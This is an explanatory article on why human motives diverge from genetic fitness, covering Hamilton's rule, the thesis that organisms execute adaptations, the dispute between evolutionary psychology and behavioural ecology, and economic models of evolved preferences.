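# Human goals that diverge from genetic fitness

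## Natural selection, fitness and what counts as a goal

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that leave more copies of themselves become more common. It produced human beings, yet people do not generally set out to leave copies of their genes. They want food, company, sex, rest, the good opinion of their neighbours and the safety of the children they have, and in rich countries a great many have one child or none. Biologists, psychologists, demographers and philosophers have written about this divergence, and a fair part of their disagreement is over words. "Fitness" has a technical meaning that differs from the everyday one, and "goal" has at least four meanings that are easily confused.

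### Selection, replicators and vehicles

Suppose that in some ancestral population a few parents responded to a hungry infant more readily than others did, and that genes accounted for part of the difference. More of their infants survived and carried the same genes, so each generation contained more parents who responded readily. Natural selection requires only variation, inheritance, and an effect of the inherited variation on reproduction. In *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, Richard Dawkins (1981) describes the process in terms of genes. Genes that dispose mothers to care for their young tend to end up in infants that live, while genes for neglect tend to end up in infants that die, so genes for care spread through the population.

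Natural selection has no planner or designer, and "design" here means only a heritable trait or bundle of traits. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich compares selection to a very simple computer program that runs in nature and replicates whatever survives. This mindless process produced the human brain, among other things.

Reproduction copies genes, not the parent. In Dawkins's terms, a gene is a replicator, something that passes on its structure more or less intact through copying. An organism is a vehicle, which houses replicators and deals with the world on their behalf. A vehicle that copes well with its surroundings leaves more copies of the replicators inside it, but the vehicle itself is not copied. A child receives a random half of each parent's genes, and as Stanovich points out, the overlap with a descendant five generations on is only one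 thirty-second. The philosopher David Hull prefers the word "interactor" because "vehicle" sounds passive and organisms are not. Stanovich concedes the point but keeps "vehicle" because he wants the word to disturb readers, whom he urges to rebel against their genes.

### Fitness as a property of a design

Fitness in biology concerns reproduction, not health as in ordinary speech. The obvious definition, the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, has two problems. First, it makes "the fittest leave the most offspring" true by definition, so the statement explains nothing. Second, the number of offspring depends partly on luck. One of two equally attentive parents may lose every child to a flood, and a biologist would learn nothing from that loss about the merits of attentive parenting.

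Most philosophers of biology answer that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break. Likewise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains, an organism can have a strong tendency to leave offspring and, through bad luck, leave none. Fitness in this sense is the expected reproductive success of a heritable design in a given environment. Because fitness belongs to the design and a woman's family size is a single result, a childless woman does not have a fitness of zero, and a mother of eight is not eight times as fit as a mother of one.

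Some philosophers hold that individuals, as well as traits, have fitness. Elliott Sober argues that an individual's fitness can't be measured and is useless for prediction. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey reply that biologists sometimes estimate a trait's fitness by studying individuals that have it. For human goals, the fitness of traits is the relevant kind, because a trait such as a readiness to feed infants can spread over a thousand generations, which no individual parent can do.

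"Expected reproductive success" hides a further complication. It is not simply the average number of young. A bird that lays more eggs than it can feed may lose the whole brood, while a neighbour with fewer chicks raises them all. Variation counts as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon the case of two organisms that both average two offspring a year, one of them steadily and the other by alternating between one and three. If each generation lives a year, then after two years the steady line has 2 × 2 = 4 members and the fluctuating line 1 × 3 = 3, and the gap widens from there. Brandon therefore wrote the fitness of an organism *O* in an environment *E* as

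A*(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) Qᵢ − f(E, σ²)

where the sum runs over each possible number of offspring Qᵢ multiplied by its probability, and *f* is a correction that depends on the variance σ² in offspring number. He admitted that *f* is a placeholder, which a biologist can fill in only after looking at the particular case. Critics say that this makes the formula a family of measurements and not a definition. Pence and Ramsey have tried to do better by defining fitness through the long-run growth of all the lineages that might descend from an individual. On any of these accounts, the design that produces the most babies this year may not be the fittest one.

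### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

A parent who feeds a child gives up food, sleep and time in which to have another child. A gene for feeding children can still spread, because the child is likely to carry it. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, the biologist W. D. Hamilton (1963) pointed out that the same reasoning applies to other relatives. He imagined a gene that makes its bearer more likely to help others to its own disadvantage. He wrote that whether the gene spreads depends on whether the behaviour benefits the gene, not the animal. Helping a relative benefits the gene if the relative gains more than 1/*r* times what the helper loses, where *r* is their degree of relatedness.

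Biologists now usually write this condition, Hamilton's rule, as

rb > c

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the relative, both in expected offspring, and *r* is their relatedness, the chance that a given gene in one of them has an identical copy in the other by descent from a common ancestor. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, for half-siblings 1/4, and for first cousins 1/8. These figures are consistent with humans sharing about 99% of their genes with chimpanzees because, as *Hamilton's Rule* (Gardner, 2015) explains, relatedness measures similarity above the population average. A gene that everybody already carries can't become more common through help to a brother.

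An older sister might regularly give part of her food to her younger brother. If she has one fewer child as a result (c = 1) and her brother, better nourished, has three more (b = 3), then with r = 1/2, rb is 1.5. This is greater than c, so selection favours the habit. Counting copies of a rare gene for sharing food gives the same result. The child she forgoes would have carried the gene with probability 1/2, so she loses half a copy on average. Her brother carries it with probability 1/2 and, if he does, passes it to each child with probability 1/2, so his three extra children add an average of 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 of a copy. If he had gained only one and a half children, the gain would have been 3/8 of a copy, and the gene would have declined.

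In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) introduced the term "inclusive fitness" for the quantity used in this reasoning. An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it would be expected to have without its neighbours' help or harm, plus its effects on the reproduction of others, each weighted by relatedness. Relatives' children count only to the extent that the individual changes their number, though a common mistake is to count them all. In the biologist John Maynard Smith's example, if he helps his sister raise a child she would not otherwise have had, his inclusive fitness rises by one half, and her other children add nothing.

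Hamilton's derivation of the rule assumes that selection is slow, and he warned that the rule does not apply to new mutations, which relatives may not share. Gardner adds that biologists still disagree about how well the theory works when genes interact in complicated ways. He also notes that animals need not recognize their kin for the rule to operate, contrary to a persistent misreading. Where animals stay close to their birthplace, neighbours are related on average, so a gene for helping whoever is nearby can spread.

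Hamilton concluded that each organism should behave so that it "appears to be attempting" to maximize its inclusive fitness, which is different from actually attempting to. In Dawkins's example, a man who catches a high ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, though he may not know what a differential equation is. Similarly, an organism can behave as if it had done the calculations in Hamilton's rule, though it is the biologist who does them.

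### Proximate and evolutionary causes

A father may get up at three in the morning to feed a crying baby because the noise woke him, he finds it unbearable, he loves the child and it is his turn. He may also do so because, among his ancestors, those who responded to crying infants left more descendants than those who didn't. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Ernst Mayr (1961) called the immediate kind of cause proximate and the evolutionary kind ultimate, and held that they answer different questions and do not compete. His main example was bird migration. The proximate cause of a bird's departure for South America is a drop in temperature or a change in day length, and the ultimate cause is the selection that gave the bird a genetic programme that responds to such signals. In *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues note that Mayr's distinction is still widely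 used, but ask whether it has outlived its usefulness.

"Evolutionary cause" is a safer term than "ultimate cause", because "ultimate" suggests that the evolutionary cause is the real motive and the proximate one a cover for it. Even specialists can write as though this were so. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* (2025), on parents who abandon or kill their infants, first separates the two kinds of cause clearly, but then describes evolutionary pressures as what drives the parents' decisions "at a deeper level". Those pressures acted on the parents' ancestors, whereas the parents themselves are influenced by depression, poverty, fear or stigma, along with whatever dispositions they inherited.

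The two levels inform each other. In *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, Al-Shawaf, Lewis and Acevedo (2026) argue that a claim about what an emotion evolved to do yields predictions about how it works today, which psychologists can test. If disgust evolved to keep people away from sources of infection, it should be weaker when the source is their own child, who needs cleaning and feeding, and studies have found that it is. They propose that the function of parental love is to raise, protect and equip offspring, but they stress that their list of functions is tentative.

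### Four meanings of "goal"

What, then, is the goal of feeding a child?

In the most familiar sense, a goal is an aim represented in the mind. A father giving his baby a bottle, for example, wants the baby fed, quiet and well. These aims guide what he does. If the baby refuses the bottle, he warms the milk or tries a different teat, and he stops when the baby has had enough. He may not be able to put all his aims into words, but they are still facts about him.

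A goal can also be the function of a mechanism, meaning the effect that explains why the mechanism exists. The disposition to respond to crying exists because it kept ancestral infants alive, and with them copies of the genes behind it. A mechanism can have a function without anyone having its effect in mind. *Potential communications*, an article on how infants affect their caregivers, separates a newborn's spontaneous cry, which moves adults powerfully without the infant intending it, from the later cry of a child who has learned what crying achieves and cries with that aim. A good effect is not always a function. If a father gets to know his neighbours through his baby, he benefits from having fed it, but that benefit is not part of why parental care evolved.

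"Goal" can also mean the outcome that behaviour tends to bring about. An observer who knew nothing of the father's thoughts or of evolution could watch him for a month and report that his movements reliably end in a fed baby. This sense requires only a pattern of behaviour and a set of surroundings, so the outcome may change if the surroundings do, even if the father's aims stay the same.

Finally, the interest of a gene is a metaphor. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in 1979 that genes "cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". Dawkins replied that biologists define selfishness by effects, not motives, so even an oak could count as altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so spared the saplings around it. His usage is consistent with that definition, and Midgley's objection misses it. Her worry is still somewhat relevant to readers who forget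 the definition and start to think of genes as having plans. Saying that feeding the baby is in a gene's interest means that feeding the baby tends to increase the gene's share of the population. Even "function" would be too strong a word here because DNA, as Dawkins remarks in *Replicators and Vehicles*, is not for anything in the way that wings are for flying.

When a parent feeds her own child, the four senses of "goal" coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. In adoption they differ. An adoptive mother has the same aim as any other mother, and her tenderness has the same evolved function, but in this case it doesn't perform that function. The outcome is that a child unrelated to her grows up, which doesn't directly help spread her genes for tenderness. Spreading her genes is the function of her tenderness, not her aim, so it would be a mistake to conclude that she was really trying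 to spread them and picked the wrong child.

Whole populations raise the same difficulty. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and had children at the current birth rate for each age. Replacement level is the rate at which a generation just replaces itself, about 2.1 children per woman where few people die young. *A Biologist's Perspective on Human Evolutionary Demography* (Low 2024) reports a 2014 analysis that put 48% of the world's people in countries below that level. Both rates count births in a population and not the success of a heritable design, so neither measures fitness. But they do show that many healthy, well-fed people have fewer children than they could raise. These same people get up at night to care for the children they do have. In which of the four senses, if any, do they have fitness as a goal?

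## The thesis that organisms execute adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists generally answer that fitness is a human goal only in the sense that it is the function of the mechanisms behind human behaviour. These mechanisms exist because they promoted fitness, but they are directed at other things, and the behaviour they produce may not promote fitness at all in modern conditions. The best-known statement of this view is in John Tooby and Leda Cosmides's *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), which describes individual organisms as "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". A fitness-maximizer does whatever best promotes its fitness in present conditions, while an adaptation-executor (the usual spelling now) behaves as it does because its evolved mechanisms respond to cues, whether or not the result now raises fitness.

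### From past selection to present behaviour

*The Past Explains the Present*, an earlier paper by Tooby and Cosmides (1990), sets out the argument behind the slogan at length. It starts from the fact that selection works only through reproduction that has already happened. A woman receives her genes at conception, before she meets the conditions of her life, so those conditions can't have shaped them. The biologist George Williams had criticized colleagues for supposing that evolution prepares species for the distant future. Tooby and Cosmides point out that the present was also the future when selection was shaping today's designs. Selection continues, but today's differences in reproduction will affect the designs of later generations.

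The next premise is that selection builds mechanisms. They define an adaptation as a set of characteristics that develops reliably in each generation and that spread because it helped its bearers or their relatives reproduce by dealing with some recurring feature of the environment. An adaptation need not look the same in every individual. In one species of cleaner fish, a female turns into a male when she becomes the largest fish in her group. The adaptation is the rule that links sex to size, and both males and females carry the whole rule.

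Behaviour results from mechanisms and the information that reaches them. Selection could only favour, over many generations, mechanisms whose responses tended to increase fitness, so it can't adjust what a person does on a particular occasion.

If this is right, behaviour promotes fitness today only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the ways the mechanisms depend on. Suppose a survey found that the people of some town behaved exactly as they should to leave the most descendants. On Tooby and Cosmides's view, this would need explaining, and the explanation would have to include the mechanisms, the history that produced them, and how the town resembles the environments in which they evolved.

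The premises about past selection and about mechanisms causing behaviour are hard to dispute, since causes precede their effects and behaviour has to come from something inside the organism. But they don't establish what the mechanisms are like. If selection had built one that could work out what promotes fitness in any conditions, executing that adaptation would amount to maximizing fitness. Tooby and Cosmides make the separate claim that such a mechanism is probably impossible, and much of the dispute with their opponents is about how close the human mind comes to it.

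### Susan's eggs

In their 1992 example, a woman named Susan is salting her eggs. Someone who regards people as fitness-maximizers would ask how this increases her fitness. An adaptationist would ask which evolved mechanisms of salt preference, if any, produce the behaviour, and how those mechanisms matched the body's need for salt and the opportunities to get it in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

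Anyone who asks how the salt increases Susan's fitness assumes that it does, and an ingenious person can always think of a way it might. Perhaps she eats a bigger breakfast, or a shared taste in food endears her to her husband. The adaptationist's question may have a dull answer, such as that Susan salts her eggs because her mother did. But it leads the investigator to look for evidence on whether people everywhere like salt, whether they like it more when their bodies are short of it, and how scarce it was where early humans lived. Susan's number of children is irrelevant to these questions, and if the salt is shortening her life, that isn't evidence against the existence of the mechanism.

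Susan would probably say that eggs taste better with salt, and that fully describes her aim. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some mechanisms work by pursuing goals, but they think these are proximate goals such as staying warm or protecting an infant.

### Confusing the process with its product

Tooby and Cosmides attribute the question about Susan's fitness to a resemblance between evolution and goal-seeking mechanisms. Selection favours designs that reproduce well, so evolution looks like a process with a goal. Some mechanisms inside organisms do have goals. They represent a certain state, such as a comfortable temperature, and change behaviour until that state comes about. People can easily confuse the evolutionary process with the psychological mechanism, and conclude that because evolution maximizes fitness, organisms must be trying to maximize it too.

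Suppose a company tries out many thermostats every year and keeps making whichever model sells best. Eventually its thermostats regulate temperature very well. Sales explain why they do, even though none of the thermostats regulates sales.

Tooby and Cosmides accept goal language as shorthand, as when physicists say that a muon "wants to decay" and nobody is misled. They object when biologists take the shorthand literally, and they quote two who seemed to do so. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the varied social systems within a species all come from a single deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Austin Hughes argued in 1987 that if biology explains a widespread behaviour at all, it must do so through the behaviour's contribution to current inclusive fitness. He considered appeals to past advantages a very weak method.

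Hughes's objection has some force, because nobody can observe the Pleistocene, and a theorist who is free to imagine a past to suit each behaviour can explain anything. Tooby and Cosmides answer that existing designs are records of the past, since eyes show that our ancestors lived in light and immune systems show that they met disease. This answer works well for light and disease, but it is less secure when they infer from male sexual jealousy that ancestral women were sometimes unfaithful. That inference depends on first showing that jealousy is an adaptation and not, say, a by-product of a more general dislike of losing things.

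### Adaptation and adaptiveness

In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons drew a related distinction. Calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its history and design, whereas calling it adaptive is a claim about its present effects. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it now does people any good. Conversely, a drill press may help its owner support a larger family, but as Tooby and Cosmides remark, it is not an adaptation, because selection did not design it.

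It follows that counting children is a poor way to find out what a trait is for. Symons points out that if fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still leave the fewest young, because they were the sickest to begin with. In his other example, people who step out of the way of trucks presumably have more children than people who don't, but experiments on how people perceive approaching objects would teach us far more about human vision than that difference would.

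Symons thought that human behaviour is not especially adaptive. He noted that people in industrial societies know they could have many more children, because some couples much like themselves do, yet few choose to copy them.

### Modelling people as if they maximized fitness

In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I* (1989), Tooby and Cosmides complained of a "direct leap" from evolutionary theory to modern behaviour, as though the question were whether people in Idaho maximize their inclusive fitness. They named the biologist Richard Alexander, among others. Many of the researchers they had in mind are now known as human behavioural ecologists. Koster, Scelza and Shenk, in *Human Behavioral Ecology* (2024), describe the field as the study of how behaviour is adaptive in its social and ecological context.

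Most behavioural ecologists rely on an assumption that the biologist Alan Grafen named the phenotypic gambit. They assume that the details of inheritance, and in practice those of psychology too, have not prevented organisms from arriving at roughly the best available behaviour, so researchers can leave them out. Sear, Lawson and Dickins (2007), in *Synthesis in the human evolutionary behavioural sciences*, call this a black-box approach. The researcher lists the options open to an individual, chooses a measurable proxy for fitness, such as food gathered per hour, calculates which option yields the most, and compares the result with what people do.

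Suppose a woman is picking berries from bushes that are ten minutes' walk apart. Each bush yields 100 berries in the first ten minutes, 60 in the next ten, then 40, then 20. If she leaves each bush after ten minutes, she gets 100 berries for every 20 minutes of walking and picking, or 5 a minute. If she leaves after twenty minutes, she gets 160 in 30 minutes, or 5.3 a minute, and after thirty minutes she gets 200 in 40, or 5 again, so twenty minutes is best. If the bushes are thirty minutes apart, staying for ten, twenty, thirty or forty minutes gives her 2.5, 3.2, 3.3 or 3.1 berries a minute, so she should stay for thirty. This is a simple case of the marginal value theorem in foraging theory, which makes the testable prediction that foragers will stay longer at each bush when the bushes are farther apart.

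The berry picker may move on when the picking gets slower than is usual for the area, without doing the arithmetic or caring about her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides accept models such as the marginal value theorem, which they say foragers approximately follow, as a way of generating hypotheses. They add that the match between model and behaviour exists because of an adaptation, which researchers still have to describe.

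Alexander, in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), replied that researchers have to study behaviour first. Selection affects mental mechanisms only through what they make organisms do, and nobody can recognize a mechanism without some idea of what it accomplishes. He recalled an entomologist who dismissed the sound-making devices on crickets' wings as no more meaningful than the creaking of a knight's armour. Biologists ignored him, because devices so elaborate were very unlikely to be accidents, and their obvious function was communication. This is a good defence of starting with behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides had themselves called the study of behaviour an essential first step, so they and Alexander differ here largely in emphasis.

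Alexander's more serious argument concerns flexibility. His father, a farmer, adopted contour planting, grass waterways and other practices that no neighbour had tried, after reading about them in magazines and university circulars and judging which would suit his land. No genes exist for grass waterways, but Alexander thought that selection had given people a general ability to weigh costs and benefits, to imitate success and to avoid imitating failure, so he expected his father's choices to contribute eventually to his father's reproduction. The conscious goal could be quite remote from that result. A man may seek reputation, which tends to bring power, which tends to bring wealth, which tends to bring the means of raising a family, while sincerely denying any interest in reproductive success.

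The two sides disagree about how to explain Tibetan polyandry, in which one woman has several husbands. J. H. Crook and S. J. Crook concluded from reproductive records that polyandry promoted fitness in certain circumstances. Symons objected that those circumstances included landlords, monasteries and taxes, none of which had existed long enough for selection to produce an adaptation to them. Alexander agreed that there are no genes for polyandry, but proposed that there are genes for making decisions that lead to polyandry where it increases fitness. He may be right, but the records can't confirm it because, as Symons says, the Crooks would hardly have concluded that people lack a disposition to learn adaptively if polyandry had turned out to reduce fitness.

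Alexander also conceded that any claim that people choose what is reproductively best carries the qualification "in the environments of history", though he maintained that he and his associates had always meant this. With that qualification, he is no longer claiming that people maximize their fitness now. The remaining disagreement is about how general the human ability to weigh costs and benefits is, and how much human surroundings have changed. Alexander believed that the human mind evolved mainly in response to other people, and that in this respect human surroundings have changed less since the Pleistocene than his critics assumed.

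Evidence from small-scale societies often seems to support his side. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, Robert Bailey found in 1985 that wealthier men were more successful in obtaining wives. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that Yanomamo men in the Amazon who had killed someone had more children, on average, than other men of the same age. But neither finding shows what the men wanted. An Efe man who works hard because he enjoys being well off may end up with the same goods and number of wives as one who works hard to leave descendants. Chagnon's comparison may also overstate the reproductive benefit of killing, because such correlations, as Symons points out, leave out the men who died.

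### The chess-program objection

One possible objection is that the dispute is only verbal. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, executed instructions and also chose moves that maximized a score, so both descriptions of it are true. In the same way, executing adaptations might simply be how organisms maximize their fitness.

Both descriptions can be true of one system, as the objection says, but the second is true of Deep Blue because of how the program worked. It generated possible continuations, scored the resulting positions, and picked the most promising move. A cruder program might only look up stored replies to familiar positions. In ordinary openings, the two could play identical moves for some time. If the game began with the knights and bishops swapped, Deep Blue could still search for good moves, but the cruder program would have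 no suitable reply stored.

Deep Blue maximized a proxy for its chances of winning, a score based on things like the pieces on the board and the safety of the king. Its programmers chose this score because a high one usually leads to a win. If the rules had changed overnight so that the first player to lose all their pieces won, the unaltered program would have kept protecting its pieces and lost. People also plan and compare options, often very cleverly, but they pursue food, comfort, status or a child's safety rather than genetic fitness. Symons makes a similar point about Dunbar's deep rule when he compares a mind that contained only the instruction to maximize offspring to a chess program that contained only the rule "win".

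In another version of the objection, organisms maximize the fitness they "expect", and their expectations come from the conditions in which their ancestors lived. On this view, a man who eats himself ill is maximizing expected fitness with outdated expectations. But this account fits any behaviour until someone specifies the expectations, and that requires describing the mechanisms and the cues they respond to, as Tooby and Cosmides wanted.

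### What happens in new conditions

Adaptation executors and fitness maximizers should behave much alike where conditions resemble those of the past, so findings such as the one about wealth and wives among the Efe are consistent with both accounts. The two should behave differently when a cue that used to correlate with reproductive success no longer does.

Tooby and Cosmides take their main example from the kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy. As adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. The proposed explanation is a mechanism that dampens sexual interest in anyone a person lived closely with in the first years of life. In ancestral groups those companions were often siblings, and children of two siblings were more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. The young people on the kibbutz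 had lived closely together but knew they were unrelated, so fitness-maximizers in their place would have had no such reason to rule each other out.

The avoidance could still be explained as having some advantage. Tooby and Cosmides invent one such explanation, that perhaps strangers are easier to deceive than people who have known you from infancy and so make more manageable spouses. They say that one can always construct such an account, which is a fair criticism of the method. But the avoidance itself is not conclusive evidence for their thesis, because other partners were available, so it may have reduced fitness very little, and some of it may have come from a shared feeling that such matches were improper.

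The Efe provide a clearer case. Tobacco and cannabis had reached them only recently, yet Bailey found that about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, with obvious damage to their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, spending eleven hours to get a supply that lasted twelve. Men who smoked heavily passed up chances to earn food and goods, so they tended to be poorer, and poorer men had more trouble finding wives. This would be bizarre behaviour for a fitness-maximizer. Symons thinks adaptationists don't need to explain it away, since nobody had reason to expect smoking to be adaptive. He also thinks that studying how the two drugs affect the brain could reveal a good deal about the mechanisms they act on.

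The thesis allows that people in new conditions may still behave in ways that serve their genes. Tooby observed that humans can't have been behaving too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because there are now so many more of them. The thesis implies only that success in new conditions isn't guaranteed, and that when behaviour goes wrong, the old cues should explain how.

### The two schools today

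Relations between the two schools have improved since 1990. Sear and colleagues reported in 2007 that the old methodological boundaries were weakening and that some research groups had begun to combine the approaches. A year later, the philosopher David Buller (2008) still called human behavioural ecology the strongest rival to Tooby and Cosmides's kind of evolutionary psychology. In a chapter titled "Evolutionary Psychology" in a handbook of human behavioural ecology, H. Clark Barrett (2024) treats the two as complementary but notes that they still differ in their theoretical assumptions and in the phenomena they study.

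Behavioural ecologists have also taken up some of the questions their critics used to raise. In their review *Human behavioral ecology*, Nettle, Gibson and colleagues (2013) include among the field's open problems how to combine models of the best strategy with knowledge of the mechanisms that produce behaviour, and how much human behaviour is maladaptive and why.

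## Why selection produces many limited motives instead of a desire for fitness

Selection favours whatever promotes fitness, yet it has produced people who want food and many other things for their own sake. A woman whose only aim was to promote her fitness would lose interest in food as soon as eating stopped helping her to reproduce. Evolutionary psychologists have argued that a mind with this single aim couldn't work. Economists have built models in which it could, but in which people who also want other things usually leave more descendants.

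### Whether fitness could be a goal at all

Tooby and Cosmides called a goal such as "maximize your fitness" probably impossible in any computational system, whether a brain or a machine. Symons called it impossible, without the "probably". He also objected to calling maladaptive behaviour "off track". A hand with six fingers is off track because the normal human design has five, but in his view maximizing fitness is not part of that design, so behaviour that fails to maximize fitness does not depart from it.

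The fullest argument comes from Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*. They argue against the idea that the mind is "domain-general", with only all-purpose procedures for learning and reasoning and no built-in content about food, kin, predators or anything else. At a minimum, they say, such a mind would do worse than one with many specialized mechanisms. Vervet monkeys, for example, have one alarm call for leopards, which sends them up a tree, another for eagles, which sends them into the bushes, and a third for snakes, which makes them stand up and search the grass. If they had only one alarm call, they wouldn't know which response to make. Cosmides and Tooby also argue that a purely domain-general mind could not have evolved even in principle, because it could not have solved problems that human ancestors did solve.

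One of their reasons is that learning by trial and error requires a standard for what counts as an error, and no general standard corresponds to fitness. Suppose a domain-general learner somehow discovered that she should avoid sex with her relatives. If she extended the lesson to other dealings with relatives, she would stop helping them, which would usually be a mistake. Another reason is that a mind with no built-in sense of what is relevant would have to consider every possible course of action, and ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion.

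Cosmides and Tooby also argue that people can't observe most of the effects of their actions on fitness. Suppose a woman would have one fewer child if she helped her brother. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping if he gains more than two children. But her help benefits her brother's genes if he gains more than half a child, and their mother's genes if he gains more than one. She can't learn her own threshold from anything she observes. According to Cosmides and Tooby, the relatives who might teach it to her have evolved to encourage her to help too much.

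These arguments work well against a mind that contains only general procedures, but they don't show that a mind with specialized machinery as well can't have fitness as a goal. A king who marries more wives because he wants as many descendants as possible has a goal very close to fitness. He can pursue it because he also has eyes, appetites, fears and knowledge. Symons's comparison with a chess program that contains only the rule "win" has the same limit. Such a program couldn't choose a move, but a program could contain that rule among many others.

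Psychologists also disagree about how much general-purpose learning can achieve. *The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* argues that such learning can serve evolutionary goals by forming new associations with cues in the environment. The claim that a desire for fitness is impossible is therefore too strong. More plausibly, such a desire could exist, but anyone who relied on it would need information that is too hard or too slow to acquire.

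### What one life can teach

Suppose that eating a certain root adds 0.01 to a woman's expected number of children, or one extra child for every hundred women who eat it. Women's families differ in size for many other reasons, so let the standard deviation of lifetime offspring be 2. Someone who wanted to detect the effect by comparing women who eat the root with women who don't could use a standard formula for the number needed in each group:

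n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation and *d* is the size of the effect. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of finding an effect where none exists, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of finding a real one. The result is 2 × 7.85 × 4 / 0.0001, or about 630,000 complete lives in each group. Even that many would be enough only if chance determined who ate the root. If richer families ate more of it, the comparison could be misleading no matter how many women it included.

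A woman has only one life, and by the time she knows how many children she will have in total, it is too late to use the information. Even if she could follow fifty neighbours who ate the root and fifty who didn't, from birth to death, the smallest difference she could reliably detect would be about 1.1 children, more than a hundred times the real effect.

Suppose a gene gives its carriers a liking for the root. In a stable population where people average two children, carriers average 2.01, so the gene becomes about half a per cent more common in each generation relative to its alternative. If a second copy of the gene adds as much as the first, the gene will go from 1% to 99% of the population's copies in about 1,800 generations, or some 46,000 years. Most mutations with so small an advantage die out by chance while they are still rare, so selection misses many useful effects. But it can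 act on effects that no individual could notice. Symons remarks that correlations too small for researchers to detect can matter greatly over evolutionary time.

Cosmides and Tooby describe selection as "counting up" the results of different designs over millions of individuals and thousands of generations. People can therefore like the root without knowing what the liking is for, just as they can feel a distaste for sex with a sibling without studying the effects of inbreeding.

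Selection can produce a response to any recurring problem that affects reproduction, "however distally" (Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow, 1992, *Evolutionary Psychology and Conceptual Integration*). The paper's examples include avoiding predators, choosing nutritious food, finding a mate and communicating. These problems involve different cues and different kinds of success, so selection tends to produce a separate motive for each.

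In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, the economist Arthur Robson (2001) describes a model in which an individual repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar sources of food. If it judged them by the offspring it had after using each, it would sometimes settle on the worse one because it has so few offspring to go by. Robson calls this a small sample problem. If the individual instead judges them by how much it gets to eat, every meal is informative. Its liking for different amounts of food stands in for the experience of a great many ancestors, and provided that this liking matches the amounts' effects on reproduction, a simple rule of thumb maximizes its expected offspring.

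Robson also explains why selection might produce likings of different strengths instead of a fixed response to every choice. A creature that may have to choose between any two of a hundred foods would need 4,950 fixed responses, one for each possible pair. It could make the same choices with only a hundred degrees of liking, one for each food.

### Likings that compensate for mistaken beliefs

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) use a model of a single choice to explain why people value anything besides descendants, when descendants are what count in evolution. "Utility" is economists' measure of how much a person wants something, and people in such models choose the option with the highest expected utility.

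A forager has a risky opportunity to eat. If she takes it, she will survive long enough to reproduce with probability *p*, and if she declines, with probability *q*. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, and she has only imperfect signals of each. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to her and failing to is worth 0. Eating is worth an additional amount *y*, whatever happens afterwards. She therefore eats if

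y + δ > 0

where δ is her own estimate of *p* − *q*. If *y* is zero, she cares only about surviving to reproduce, and she eats only when she thinks it will improve her chances. Samuelson and Swinkels ask which value of *y* selection would favour.

The model's crucial assumption is that a person converts all her signals into estimates by the same rule, although some signals are more reliable than others. A long evolutionary history could show which ones are reliable, but she wasn't born with that knowledge. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but they use it to reflect the fact that people's ways of handling information are crude compared with the variety of situations they meet.

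They prove that the best value of *y* satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

When the forager can't decide whether to eat, eating should on average make no difference to her chances. If it would improve them, selection will favour a stronger liking for food, and if it would reduce them, a weaker one.

In one of their examples, *q* is always 1/3, but the forager doesn't know this, and her impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. She perceives *p* exactly, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she cares only about surviving to reproduce, she succeeds half the time. The best value of *y* is 1/3, which raises her success rate to about 52.5%. Someone who knew *q* would eat whenever *p* was above 1/3 and would succeed 55.6% of the time. A liking for food thus makes up for part of what she loses by not knowing *q*.

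Wanting only reproductive success is best for the forager if she interprets her signals correctly. It is also best if she misjudges the clear cases but is right, on average, when the two options seem equally good to her. If people fully understood causes and probabilities, those who wanted only descendants would do strictly better than those who also wanted food and sex for their own sake.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shapes tastes, instead of just improving people's beliefs, because tastes are much easier to adjust. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever taste increases fitness, however complicated the reason. Being born with an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require far more elaborate changes to the brain. They estimate that the basic rules of grammar, some of which people do seem to be born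 with, would fill a couple of dozen pages, whereas even today's knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

The strength of a desire therefore needn't match its object's importance to fitness. People don't need a separate desire for courtship if they like sex and know what leads to it. Urges should be strongest where a person's own judgement is least useful. For example, people hardly ever have reliable information that they should stop blinking, and nobody can resist the urge to blink for long.

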